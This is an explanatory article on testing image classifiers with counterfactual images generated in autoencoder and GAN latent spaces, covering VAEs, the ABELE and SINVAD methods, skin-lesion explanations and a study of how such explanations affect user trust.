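# Testing image classifiers and detectors with counterfactual images generated in a latent space

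## Background: image classifiers, autoencoders and latent spaces

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. An object detector does this for each object it finds in an image and also marks the object's location. Testers usually evaluate both on hand-labelled images. Counterfactual testing adds generated images. The tester starts from an image and makes slightly different versions of it with a generative model, a network trained on many images to produce similar ones. The tester then checks whether the output of the classifier or detector (the tested model) changes. A version that the tested model puts in the same class as the original is an exemplar, and one that it puts in a different class is a counter-exemplar. The tester makes the changes in the generative model's latent space, a space of short lists of numbers,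 each of which represents a whole image.

### What a classifier outputs and what a test set can miss

A greyscale image is stored as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, write the classifier as a function from such grids to lists of class probabilities. For handwritten digits, the list has ten entries between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. An image that gets 0.52 for "4" and 0.45 for "9" therefore has the same predicted class as one that gets 0.99 for "4". The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class switches and the two highest probabilities are equal. Judging by these probabilities, the first image is much closer to the boundary than the second, but Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input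 Generation*, treat such probabilities as only a surrogate for confidence.

The standard test of an image classifier is its accuracy on a held-out set of labelled images not used in training. MNIST, the digit collection behind most of the early work in this field, has 10,000 test images. A classifier that gets 99.5% of them right makes 50 errors, which are too few to show how easily it mistakes each digit for each of the others, since there are 90 such mistakes. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) point out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that ordinary software usually comes with a specification. A classifier has only examples of the intended behaviour, and high accuracy on images like those examples does not guarantee high accuracy on images unlike them.

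Kang and colleagues tested how soon a deliberately introduced fault would show up in test-set error. They trained a series of digit classifiers, mixing up the labels of a growing proportion of 0s and 1s. For each classifier, they measured the error rate on ordinary test images of the two digits. They also used a generative model to search, starting from a digit of one class, for an image that the classifier put in the other, and recorded how often the search succeeded. The success rate rose steadily with the share of mixed labels, while the test-set error hardly changed until that share was large. The experiment covers only one pair of digits, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

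### Random pixels and the data manifold

Images made of random pixels are not useful for testing a classifier. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) count 256^784 possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a number with 1,889 digits. Nearly all of these images look like static rather than anything realistic. A typical digit classifier has no output for "this is not a digit", so it assigns a digit to the static. Since static has no correct class, the tester learns nothing from the result.

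Images of a given kind make up a small part of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers call that part the data manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, like the surface of the Earth, where two coordinates fix a position even though the surface sits in three-dimensional space. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy case in which the manifold is known exactly. Every image has 32 by 32 pixels and shows one line of fixed length running outward from the centre. The array has 1,024 numbers, but a single number, the angle of the line, determines the whole image. Nobody can write down the manifold for digits or street scenes, so a generative model serves as a learned approximation.

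A guided search over pixels is little better than random sampling at producing realistic images. Kang and colleagues ran the same simple search over raw pixels and over latent vectors, changing one number at a time and keeping each change that brought the image nearer to a target score. The score measured how unusual the classifier's internal activity was compared with its activity on training images. The pixel search reached the target with a speckled image that had no overall structure. The latent search did about as well on the score, and its image looked like a digit.

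### Autoencoders and the variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a shorter list of numbers z, the latent vector, and the decoder turns z back into an image x̂. Training adjusts both networks together to bring x̂ close to x, for example by minimizing the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖². Because z is shorter than x, the networks cannot simply copy the pixels.

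A plain autoencoder compresses images well but is poor at generating new ones. Its decoder is trained only on vectors that the encoder produces from training images, so its output for other vectors is unconstrained. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) explains that the latent space of such a model has no useful structure and that vectors drawn at random usually decode to meaningless images.

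Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, supplied the structure with the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs two numbers for every latent coordinate, a mean μ and a spread σ. Together they describe a cloud in the latent space, and the vector that goes to the decoder is a random draw from that cloud:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Writing the draw in this form is called the reparameterization trick. Training traces the error at the output back through the networks to find which way to adjust each weight, but it cannot do this through a random draw. *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) explains that with ε as an extra input, everything between the encoder's output and the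 loss is an ordinary continuous function. If μ is 1.0, σ is 0.2 and ε is −0.5, then z is 0.9. Raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, so the encoder gets a usable training signal.

In the common case where all the distributions are normal, training minimises the average of this loss over images and draws of ε:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² / (2s²) + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The first part is the reconstruction term, weighted by a constant s. The second, the Kullback–Leibler term, measures how far the cloud for this image departs from N(0, I), and is zero only when the two coincide. Minimizing the sum is justified because its negative, averaged over ε, is a lower bound, up to a constant, on the logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to x. Computing that probability directly would mean averaging over all latent vectors, almost none of which could have produced x. The encoder narrows the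 calculation to those that plausibly did.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. Reconstruction alone favours tiny clouds far apart, because then the decoder never confuses two images, but this leaves the space between the clouds as empty as in a plain autoencoder. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises clouds for being narrow or far from the origin. For a coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1, the penalty is zero. It rises to 2 if the mean moves to 2, or to about 1.8 if the mean stays at 0 and the spread shrinks to 0.1. The clouds therefore stay fairly broad and overlap around the origin, so a vector drawn from N(0, I) has a good chance of landing where the decoder has been trained. If the Kullback–Leibler term dominated completely, every image would have the same cloud and z would carry no information.

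Overlap also makes nearby vectors decode to similar images, according to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018). If the clouds of images A and B overlap, a vector drawn for A will sometimes land where B's cloud is denser, and the decoder will then produce something closer to B. The reconstruction error is small if A and B are two similar 4s, but large if A is a 4 and B is a 0. Since the Kullback–Leibler term forces some overlap, the reconstruction error is lowest when images that look alike are side by side.

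A standard VAE achieves this only in parts of its latent space. Burgess and colleagues trained one on pictures of a single bright spot on a black canvas that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model spread those two properties over four latent coordinates. Small steps mostly moved the spot a little, but at some places a small step made it jump, or the decoder drew two spots. With 150 times the weight on the Kullback–Leibler term, the model used two coordinates and the jumps disappeared. *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) reports the same pattern for sketches of cats and pigs, with in-between drawings becoming more coherent at higher weights. The extra weight usually makes reconstructions less accurate, and VAE images already tend to be blurred.

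### Moving through the latent space

A tester can start with a scan of a handwritten 4, which the encoder converts to a latent vector. This vector (or the scan itself) is the seed, the point from which a search starts. The tester holds every coordinate but one fixed, varies the remaining one from −3 to 3 in steps, and decodes the vector at each step. This range covers about 99.7% of a standard normal distribution, so it stays where training images are common. The effect on the image depends on what the coordinate came to represent during training. It might be the thickness of the stroke, or slant, so that the 4 is upright at one end of the range and leans at the other. Nobody assigns these meanings in advance, and one coordinate often mixes several of them.

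The same movement can also take the digit out of its class. Byun and colleagues show a VAE with only two latent coordinates, in which each digit forms its own cluster but the 4s and 9s intermingle. Changing a coordinate so that a 4's vector moves into the mixed area gradually closes the open top of the 4, and the decoded image may look like both a 4 and a 9. The tested model's predicted class switches at some point along the way, so this path of recognisable images crosses the model's decision boundary.

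Interpolation moves all coordinates together, from one image to another. Kang and colleagues give the recipe for pixels and for latent vectors, where E is the encoder, D the decoder, and t runs from 0 to 1:

pixels: xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

latent vectors: xₜ = D((1 − t) E(x₀) + t E(x₁))

Pixel interpolation fades one picture out while the other fades in. In Berthelot and colleagues' collection of line images, the halfway point between a horizontal and a vertical line is a picture of both at half brightness, which lies off the manifold because no image in the collection has two lines. A good latent interpolation shows one line at 45 degrees at the halfway point. Their VAE produced intermediate pictures that looked like real lines, but the angle did not follow a smooth or short path from start to end. Equal steps in the latent space therefore do not guarantee equal steps in appearance.

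Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how similar two images look. Doersch compares a handwritten 2 with a copy shifted by half a pixel and with a malformed digit that hardly resembles a 2. The squared pixel distance is 0.2693 to the shifted copy but only 0.0387 to the malformed digit.

### Other generative models

In a conditional VAE, the encoder and decoder also receive a class label. After training, the tester can set the label to the digit 4 and vary the latent vector to get different 4s. The label makes an image of the requested class much more likely but does not guarantee it.

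An adversarial autoencoder replaces the VAE's Kullback–Leibler term with a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's latent vectors from random samples from the chosen distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues found in *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) that, on MNIST with two latent coordinates, this method filled the latent space, while a VAE of the same design left local gaps.

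In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that turns random latent vectors into images competes with a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. The basic design has no encoder, so a search of the latent space usually starts from a random vector instead of a chosen photograph.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Training adds noise to images gradually until almost nothing else remains, and teaches a network to reverse the process. The starting noise serves as the latent vector, and in text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt specifies the class.

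### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and the correct output for it. Software testers call the source of the correct output an oracle. For a held-out test set, the oracle is the people who labelled the images. But a plain VAE generates images without labels, as Byun and colleagues note, and labelling them by hand brings back much of the work that automatic generation was meant to save.

Testers usually assume a label for each generated image. An image decoded from a latent point near a seed inherits the seed's class, and an image from a conditional model gets the class that the tester requested. Either assumption can fail, and how often depends on the dataset and generator. Maryam and colleagues illustrate this with three generated images that a digit classifier had apparently misclassified. People agreed with the expected label of the first, a 9. The second was a clear digit but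 no longer belonged to its expected class, and the third was not a digit. Doersch's VAE, sampled at random, also produced a significant number of digits that fall between two classes, such as one between a 7 and a 9.

When the tested model outputs "9" for an image made from a 4, it may have misclassified the image, or the decoder may have drawn a 9. The class probabilities look the same in both cases, so deciding which happened requires a judgement from outside the tested model.

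## Exemplars and counter-exemplars

Let b(x) be the class that the tested model assigns to the original image x. A generated image x′ close to x is an exemplar if b(x′) = b(x) and a counter-exemplar if b(x′) ≠ b(x). Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) use the terms this way in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. Their program, ABELE, generates both kinds of image to explain a single decision of a classifier.

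Neither definition depends on the correct class of x′, so a counter-exemplar shows that the model's output has changed, but not whether it should have. Suppose x is a 9, and the decoder generates a version whose loop has opened so far that people would read it as a 4. The image is a counter-exemplar if the tested model correctly outputs "4", and an exemplar if the model still outputs "9", which is now wrong. If the model misclassifies x itself, it assigns the same wrong class to every exemplar of x.

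### Prototypes, criticisms and saliency maps

Exemplars are easy to confuse with prototypes. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) describes a method that picks prototypes, which are typical images in a dataset, and criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent badly. For handwritten 7s, a prototype might be a plain 7 and a criticism a 7 with a bar through its stem. Guidotti and colleagues point out that such methods select existing images without using the tested model, so retraining the classifier would not change the prototypes, though it could turn an exemplar into a counter-exemplar.

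A saliency map marks how much each pixel of x contributed to the model's output. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, distinguish saliency methods, which identify the features that support the current prediction, from counterfactual methods, which identify what would have to change for the prediction to change. For example, a saliency map of a 9 may highlight the loop without showing which alteration of the loop would produce a "4". A counter-exemplar shows one such alteration in full, but it may also alter the slant and the stroke, in which case it doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

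### How ABELE works

ABELE needs only the tested model's outputs, so it works on any image classifier that a tester can query freely. It adapts LORE, an earlier method that Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) designed for tabular data such as loan applications and presented in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE relies on the idea that a decision boundary can be very complicated overall but simple near any one case, so a small, readable model can imitate the classifier in that neighbourhood. ABELE builds the neighbourhood in the latent space of an adversarial autoencoder.

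The encoder first turns x into a latent vector z. ABELE then breeds neighbours of z with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates of each generation and recombines them. It runs the search twice, once for neighbours that the tested model puts in the same class as x and once for neighbours in other classes. LORE scores a candidate h as follows:

same-class search: score = same + (1 − d) − copy

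other-class search: score = different + (1 − d) − copy

Here d is the distance between h and the starting point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Same" is 1 if the tested model gives h the class of x and 0 otherwise, "different" is the reverse, and "copy" is 1 only if h is identical to the starting point. In the other-class search, a candidate in another class scores 1.9 at distance 0.1 and 1.1 at distance 0.9, while a candidate in the original class scores 0.9 at distance 0.1. The search therefore puts class before closeness, which drives the population towards points just across the boundary.

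Each search starts with many copies of the original. In every generation, the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, swaps some coordinates between pairs of them, and replaces others with random values. In tests on tabular data, Guidotti and colleagues found that scores levelled off after about 10 generations and that 1,000 neighbours were a good compromise between accuracy and running time. Half the neighbours come from each search, because purely random sampling around x might return almost no neighbours from other classes, leaving the small model no boundary to learn.

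ABELE next uses the autoencoder's discriminator to score each latent vector from 0 to 1, and by default rejects vectors that score below 0.5. A higher threshold keeps only the more plausible vectors, while a lower one speeds up the process. Because the discriminator scores latent vectors rather than images, a vector can pass and still decode into a blurred shape or a clear image of another class.

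The decoder turns the surviving vectors into images, and the tested model classifies them. ABELE then fits a decision tree that predicts these classes from the latent vectors. Each path through the tree is a series of conditions on single coordinates, such as coordinate 3 exceeding 0.5, and ends in a class. The path that z follows is the decision rule for x. Paths that end in another class are candidate counterfactual rules, and ABELE keeps those with the fewest conditions that z doesn't meet.

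Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this last choice with a loan. The applicant is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The tree refuses the loan by the rule "age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900". Of the four paths to approval, one requires only an income above 900, another requires only a different job, and the other two each require two changes, such as an age above 25 and an income above 1,500. The method keeps the two paths that require a single change. Because it counts changed conditions and ignores how far each value has to move, the rule with the fewest changes may not lead to the nearest image when the method runs in a latent space.

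ABELE draws new random latent vectors, keeps those that satisfy the decision rule and pass the discriminator, and decodes them into the exemplars that a user sees. It makes counter-exemplars the same way, from vectors that satisfy a counterfactual rule. Neither check runs the tested model, so whether the model assigns a finished image the expected class depends on how well the tree imitates the model. Testers should therefore run each finished image through the model before counting it as an exemplar or counter-exemplar.

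ABELE also computes a saliency map by taking the median difference between x and the exemplars at each pixel. Guidotti and colleagues interpret a difference near zero as a part that has to stay as it is, such as the leg of a 9, and a large difference as a part that can vary. But a difference near zero does not necessarily mean that a part has to stay as it is, because exemplars also match x wherever the decoder rarely produces anything different. This is why the empty background of a digit looks as fixed as its leg.

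### Tests on digits, clothing and small photographs

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on three image datasets with ten classes each. They used 4 latent coordinates for MNIST, 8 for Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and 16 for CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of subjects such as planes and cats). For each dataset, they explained a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). The networks were between 92% and 99% accurate. The forests reached 97% on MNIST and 87% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

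The autoencoders were less impressive. The typical reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 was about 20 for training images and 45 for new ones, evidently on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Sixteen numbers are very few to represent a colour photograph with 3,072 values. The paper's printed exemplars come only from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

For one image of a 9, the exemplars include shapes very close to a 4, but the network still outputs "9" as long as the top of the loop stays closed. It classifies a counter-exemplar with a gap at the top as a 4, and another with too thin a lower part as a 7. In the clothing collection, it classifies an ankle boot with a poorly defined neck as a sneaker. Guidotti and colleagues also interpolated in the latent space between an image and its counter-exemplar, producing a series of images along which the class changes. Most people would probably agree that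 a 9 with a wide gap at the top is a 4. These counter-exemplars look like evidence that the network has learned a sensible distinction, and they don't reveal an error.

The main numerical test compared ABELE with LIME, a popular explanation method that hides random patches of an image and fits a linear model to the effect on the output. It measured fidelity, the share of neighbours for which the simple model (a tree for ABELE, a linear model for LIME) gives the same class as the tested model. ABELE had higher fidelity on the random forests. LIME was slightly ahead on the neural networks, although ABELE's results varied much less from image to image. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that ABELE is the more faithful of the two, but the result on the networks weakens that conclusion. The comparison is also uneven because each method is scored on its own neighbours, which are images with missing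 patches for LIME and decoded images for ABELE.

Guidotti and colleagues tested the images on a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of people. This classifier assigns a new image the class of the most similar image in its set. They gave it either a small set of ABELE's exemplars and counter-exemplars or a set of prototypes and criticisms chosen by the method of Kim and colleagues. ABELE's set gave higher accuracy with one to four images, but its accuracy fell with more images, and the method of Kim and colleagues did better. The test shows that a few generated images carry usable information about the classes, but it can't show whether they help a person understand the classifier.

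In another test, ABELE's saliency maps for the MNIST network changed much less than LIME's when random noise was added to images without changing the predicted class (0.38 against 1.49, where lower is steadier), though a plain gradient method was about as steady. In *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024) later removed pixels from 200 skin images, starting with those each map ranked as most important. If the ranking is good, the model's score for the class falls quickly, so the area under the score curve is small. The average area was 0.461 for ABELE and 0.736 for LIME.

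### Skin lesions

Skin images are a harder case than digits because they are larger, the classes resemble one another and a layperson can't judge the result. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) applied ABELE to them in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*. They used 25,331 labelled close-up images from the ISIC 2019 challenge, an international competition, covering eight classes of lesion, including melanoma. They tested a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, which they pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained further on 80% of the lesion images.

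Accuracy here is the average recall across classes, where recall is the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly. This balanced accuracy was 0.838 on the remaining 20% of the labelled images and 0.488 on the official test set. Metta and colleagues suggest that the official set's ninth category, "unknown", may have contributed, since the model was not trained to reject images. That can explain only part of the drop. If the official score weights all nine classes equally, a model that got every unknown image wrong but kept an average recall of 0.838 on the other eight classes would still score 0.745. The actual score of 0.488 implies an average recall of at most about 0.55 on those eight. ABELE's explanations describe this model's decision boundaries, many of which were evidently wrong for the official test images.

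The autoencoder was the hardest part to build. Standard training ended in mode collapse, a common failure of adversarial training in which the network produces only a few kinds of output. A collapsed decoder would ruin a counterfactual test, because the tester would never see how the classifier treats lesions the decoder cannot generate. Metta and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder in six stages. They trained a small version on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, passed its weights to a larger version for 14 by 14 pixels, and kept doubling the image size up to 224 by 224. This let the network learn the overall shape of a lesion before its fine detail.

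It also helped to give the discriminator whole batches, so that it could reject those whose members were too alike, and to make the autoencoder reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. The finished model had 256 latent features. Its reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common class of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest, so counterfactual images of rare lesions deserve less confidence.

For one image, which the ResNet classified as a melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole), Metta and colleagues print the full result. The tested model classified the 100 generated neighbours like this:

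| Class assigned by the tested model | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus | 41 |
| Benign keratosis | 26 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 18 |
| Dermatofibroma | 11 |
| Actinic keratosis | 4 |

The decision rule for "nevus" uses six of the 256 features:

feature 7 > −1.01, feature 99 ≤ 0.07, feature 225 > −0.75, feature 255 ≤ −0.02, feature 238 > 0.15, feature 137 ≤ −0.14

The counterfactual rule's only condition is that feature 7 falls to −1.01 or below, which changes the tree's prediction to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The rule doesn't show what feature 7 looks like, and Metta and colleagues treat the notation as internal to the program. To see what the feature looks like, a tester has to decode vectors on both sides of the threshold and compare the images. The threshold is approximate because the tree was fitted to a limited sample of neighbours.

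The counterfactual class was not the most common alternative. Benign keratosis had more neighbours than basal cell carcinoma, but changing one condition in the tree was enough to reach the carcinoma. In a second case in the 2024 paper, the image was a basal cell carcinoma, and its neighbours were 34 nevi, 28 dermatofibromas, 24 basal cell carcinomas and 14 vascular lesions. The counterfactual rule again led to a less common class, "vascular lesion", which was the rarest of the four. One counter-exemplar is therefore a poor guide to which mistakes a model is most likely to make.

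The tested model classified no image in the mole's neighbourhood as melanoma. But the search could easily have missed a small melanoma region, because the space has 256 dimensions and the search rewards any nearby image of a different class, not melanoma in particular.

The program's web interface shows four exemplars and one counter-exemplar. The program selects a counter-exemplar that is close to the input image x but strongly classified as something else, according to *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021). These aims conflict because the closest images of another class lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier gives two classes nearly equal probabilities. The counter-exemplar shown will therefore often lie some way past the boundary, and a smaller change to x might already have changed the class.

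Neighbours in this latent space often seem to share a diagnosis, but not reliably enough to label a generated lesion. Metta and colleagues reduced the space from 256 dimensions to two while preserving the distances between images as well as they could. A separate classifier given only these two coordinates distinguished melanoma from benign keratosis with 85.6% accuracy and melanoma from nevus with 78.5%. However, the classes differ greatly in size, so always guessing the more common one would also have scored well above 50%.

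Kelly and colleagues raise the more basic objection that methods of this kind explain one black box with another. When a decoded lesion changes class, the cause may lie in the tested model's decision boundary or in the decoder, which might, for instance, redden the surrounding skin whenever feature 7 falls. Their own method uses no generative model. It starts from an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds a similar one that it labels diseased. It then shifts a patch of the healthy image step by step towards the pixel values that mattered in the diseased one, until the class changes. On brain scans and skin lesions, the results stayed closer to the originals than those of generative methods.

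Kelly and colleagues accept that such images may be medically implausible, but argue that closeness to the original image matters more than realism when auditing a classifier. This is convincing if the auditor wants to locate the decision boundary. To test whether the model will fail on real patients, however, a tester needs images that could have come from a real patient, and a decoder helps with this even though its realism is imperfect.

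### Whether the images help people

Metta and colleagues also ran the experiment with people that the original ABELE paper lacked. In the 2021 and 2024 papers they report a survey of 156 participants, 94% of whom had a scientific background and 27% an education in medicine or dermatology. There were ten questions, each with four parts:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two classes.
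2. They saw another lesion with the tested model's classification, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. They saw the same lesion and classification with ABELE's explanation, and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars had helped, and how far they trusted the explanations.

In the sixth question, both the classification and the explanation supporting it were deliberately wrong. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct.

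Participants chose the right class 82.02% of the time. The average was 91.26% for those with medical training and 78.67% for those without, both well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. But no group did the task without the explanations, so it is impossible to tell how much of the success came from the generated images and how much from the choice of lesions or the introduction to skin cancer that everyone received.

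Average confidence in the model's classification rose from 67.69 to 77.12 after participants saw the explanation. Metta and colleagues named one question as an exception in 2021 and two in 2024. The most important result concerns the sixth question, where the model's classification was wrong and confidence rose by 21.95 points, more than for any other question. Confidence there started at 53.08, the lowest of the ten, which suggests that many participants had noticed something wrong. The explanation then raised it to about 75, removing most of a justified doubt. If the ten questions count equally, confidence in the wrong classification began about 16 points below the average for the correct ones and ended about 2 points below it.

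Metta and colleagues suggest that people resist one piece of wrong advice but give way when further advice agrees with it. The low starting point also left more room for a rise. Under either explanation, an increase in trust is a doubtful measure of success. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that trust should match how well a system performs. They measured this match in 418 British adults who judged 15 skin-lesion predictions with saliency maps. Experience with the cases did not improve the match. Only one kind of introduction reliably affected it, and only for judgements of single cases. That introduction warned participants that blurring, rotating or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction while the lesion stayed the same.

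Evidence from other settings is similar. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, cites experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the system too much. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that some studies found counterfactual explanations increased trust, while others found no effect. In its own experiment, explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance on the system only when people could see all the relevant features.

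The medically trained participants in Metta and colleagues' survey lost more confidence after seeing an error than participants did overall. Their average confidence was 78.04 over the first five questions, 56.19 on the one with the error and 63.95 over the last four. Nobody had told them about the error, so they must have recognised or at least suspected it, and they stayed wary afterwards. Among all participants, the average fell only from 68.75 over the first five questions to 66.71 over the last four, which was not statistically significant. People who can judge a lesion themselves seem better placed to use such images critically, and a tester would also need them to decide whether a counter-exemplar is an error.

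Both groups found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. Metta and colleagues think this may be due to the number of classes. With two classes, a viewer who sees what the lesion is not can infer what it is, but with eight, a counter-exemplar illustrates only one of seven alternatives.

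## Searching the latent space for errors

Random sampling rarely produces an image that a good classifier gets wrong. Byun and colleagues decoded 300,256 random latent vectors to collect 1,000 digits that their classifier put in a different class from the one they had requested. A search needs fewer images because it uses the tested model's responses to earlier images to choose the next ones. It scores each candidate with a formula called an objective function.

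The formula depends on what the tester wants. In a boundary search, the tester starts from a seed and looks for the nearest image at which the predicted class changes. If z₀ is the seed's latent vector, D the decoder and b the class that the tested model assigns, the task is:

minimise ‖z − z₀‖, subject to b(D(z)) ≠ b(D(z₀))

In a requested-class search, the tester asks a conditional decoder for an image of class c and looks for a latent vector whose image the tested model puts in some other class:

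maximise L = −log p(c | D(z, c)), with z close to z₀

Here p is the probability that the tested model assigns to c. The loss L is near 0 when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

A boundary image shows where the model's prediction changes from one class to another, and people may be unable to classify it either. A successful requested-class search finds an error, provided the image really shows c.

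### SINVAD

SINVAD, the program that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2020, runs boundary searches in the latent space of a VAE. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, describe it in more detail and test it on more data. It has two search algorithms. Hill climbing is the one-number-at-a-time search that Kang and colleagues used to compare latent vectors with pixels, with each change drawn from a standard normal distribution. For boundary images they use a genetic algorithm, which made smaller changes to the seed in their experiments. It minimises this fitness, where E is the encoder and x₀ the seed image:

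f(x) = ∞ if b(x) = b(x₀)

f(x) = ‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖ otherwise

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode a test image to get the seed vector, which has 400 coordinates in the digit experiments.
2. Create a population by adding standard normal noise to copies of the seed vector.
3. Decode every candidate, run the tested model on the images and compute the fitness.
4. Favour candidates with low fitness as parents, cut pairs of them at the same position, and join the front of one to the back of the other.
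5. Add a little noise to the offspring and return some randomly chosen coordinates to the seed's values.
6. Repeat from step 3.

Resetting coordinates in step 5 removes changes that the new class does not depend on. Kang and colleagues found that this made the search much faster.

A made-up latent space with two coordinates shows how the fitness works. Suppose the seed is a 4 at (0.40, −0.30), the only other class nearby is 9, and the tested model gives "4" this probability:

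p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), with u = 4 − 3z₁ + 2z₂

At the seed, u is 2.2 and p is 0.90. The predicted class switches where u is 0.

| Candidate | Probability of "4" | Predicted class | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, −0.50) | 0.71 | 4 | ∞ |
| (1.10, −0.90) | 0.25 | 9 | 0.92 |
| (1.30, −0.40) | 0.33 | 9 | 0.91 |
| (1.10, −0.40) | 0.48 | 9 | 0.71 |

The last candidate is a child of the two above it. It takes its first coordinate from one parent and its second from the other, and it is closer to the seed than either parent. The boundary point nearest the seed is about (0.91, −0.64), at a distance of 0.61. Later generations would approach this point from the far side of the boundary.

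The drawback of the infinite value is that the candidate (0.70, −0.50) scores no better than an exact copy of the seed, even though it is closer to the boundary. The algorithm therefore cannot rank the candidates until the initial noise moves at least one of them into another class. This noise is large. In 400 coordinates, its typical length is √400 = 20, about the length of a vector drawn at random from the VAE's own distribution, so SINVAD starts far from the seed and then moves back toward it.

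The images SINVAD finds are close to the boundary between classes. On average, the two highest class probabilities differed by 0.06 for its digits and by 0.996 for ordinary test digits. The differences were 0.13 and 0.92 for clothing. For photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they were 0.04 and 0.20 after the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The photographs are the weakest evidence because the classifier's confidence was seldom high on ordinary photographs either. People also found SINVAD's digits and letters confusing, so most of these images are better evidence of where the boundary lies than of errors.

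To target a class t, Kang and colleagues make the fitness infinite unless the tested model outputs t. This search often fails, and they call the proportion of attempts that succeed the class escape rate. A high rate for 4 to 9 means that the model easily switches from "4" to "9". In 2020 they showed, for 0s and 1s, that this rate reacts to mixed-up training labels sooner than test-set error does. The 2024 paper repeats the experiment with three pairs of digits and three pairs of ImageNet classes, such as airliner and dog. When at most 10% of the labels were mixed, the share of mixed labels had a correlation of 0.88 with the escape rate and 0.53 with test-set error for digits, and 0.83 and 0.45 for the photographs. With 20% or more mixed, the two measures did about equally well. However, Kang and colleagues chose pairs that the classifier rarely confused to begin with, where a new confusion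 is easiest to notice.

SINVAD can also compare two classifiers. It searches near the seed for an image for which one network no longer predicts the class that the other gave the seed, favouring images on which their probabilities differ widely. If the networks assign different classes to an image that clearly belongs to a single class, at least one of them is wrong. The tester can therefore detect an error without a label, but still has to find out which network is wrong.

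### Giving the search a direction

A search can make better use of the model's class probabilities than SINVAD does. Mimicry, a program by Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, starts from a generated image and looks up its second most probable class. It then generates an image of that class and mixes the two latent vectors:

w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁

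Here w₀ belongs to the original image and w₁ to the image of the other class. The generator is a GAN whose latent vector has several layers, some for overall shape and others for texture or colour, and the search chooses a separate weight κ for each layer. Its main score is the difference between the two relevant class probabilities divided by their sum, so a score of zero means the image is on the boundary. In the two-coordinate example, the seed scores 0.80 and the candidate (0.70, −0.50) scores 0.42. This step therefore counts as progress under Mimicry's score but is worthless under SINVAD's.

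Weißl and colleagues allowed each program 15,000 runs of the tested model per image. SINVAD and Mimicry came about equally close to the boundary on MNIST, but SINVAD did much worse than Mimicry on CIFAR-10 and on ten animal classes from ImageNet. SINVAD's images also tended to drift away from the boundary under test. The original class was no longer among the two most probable for 1% of its MNIST images, 30% of its CIFAR-10 images and 59% of its ImageNet images, compared with 0%, 0% and 7% for Mimicry.

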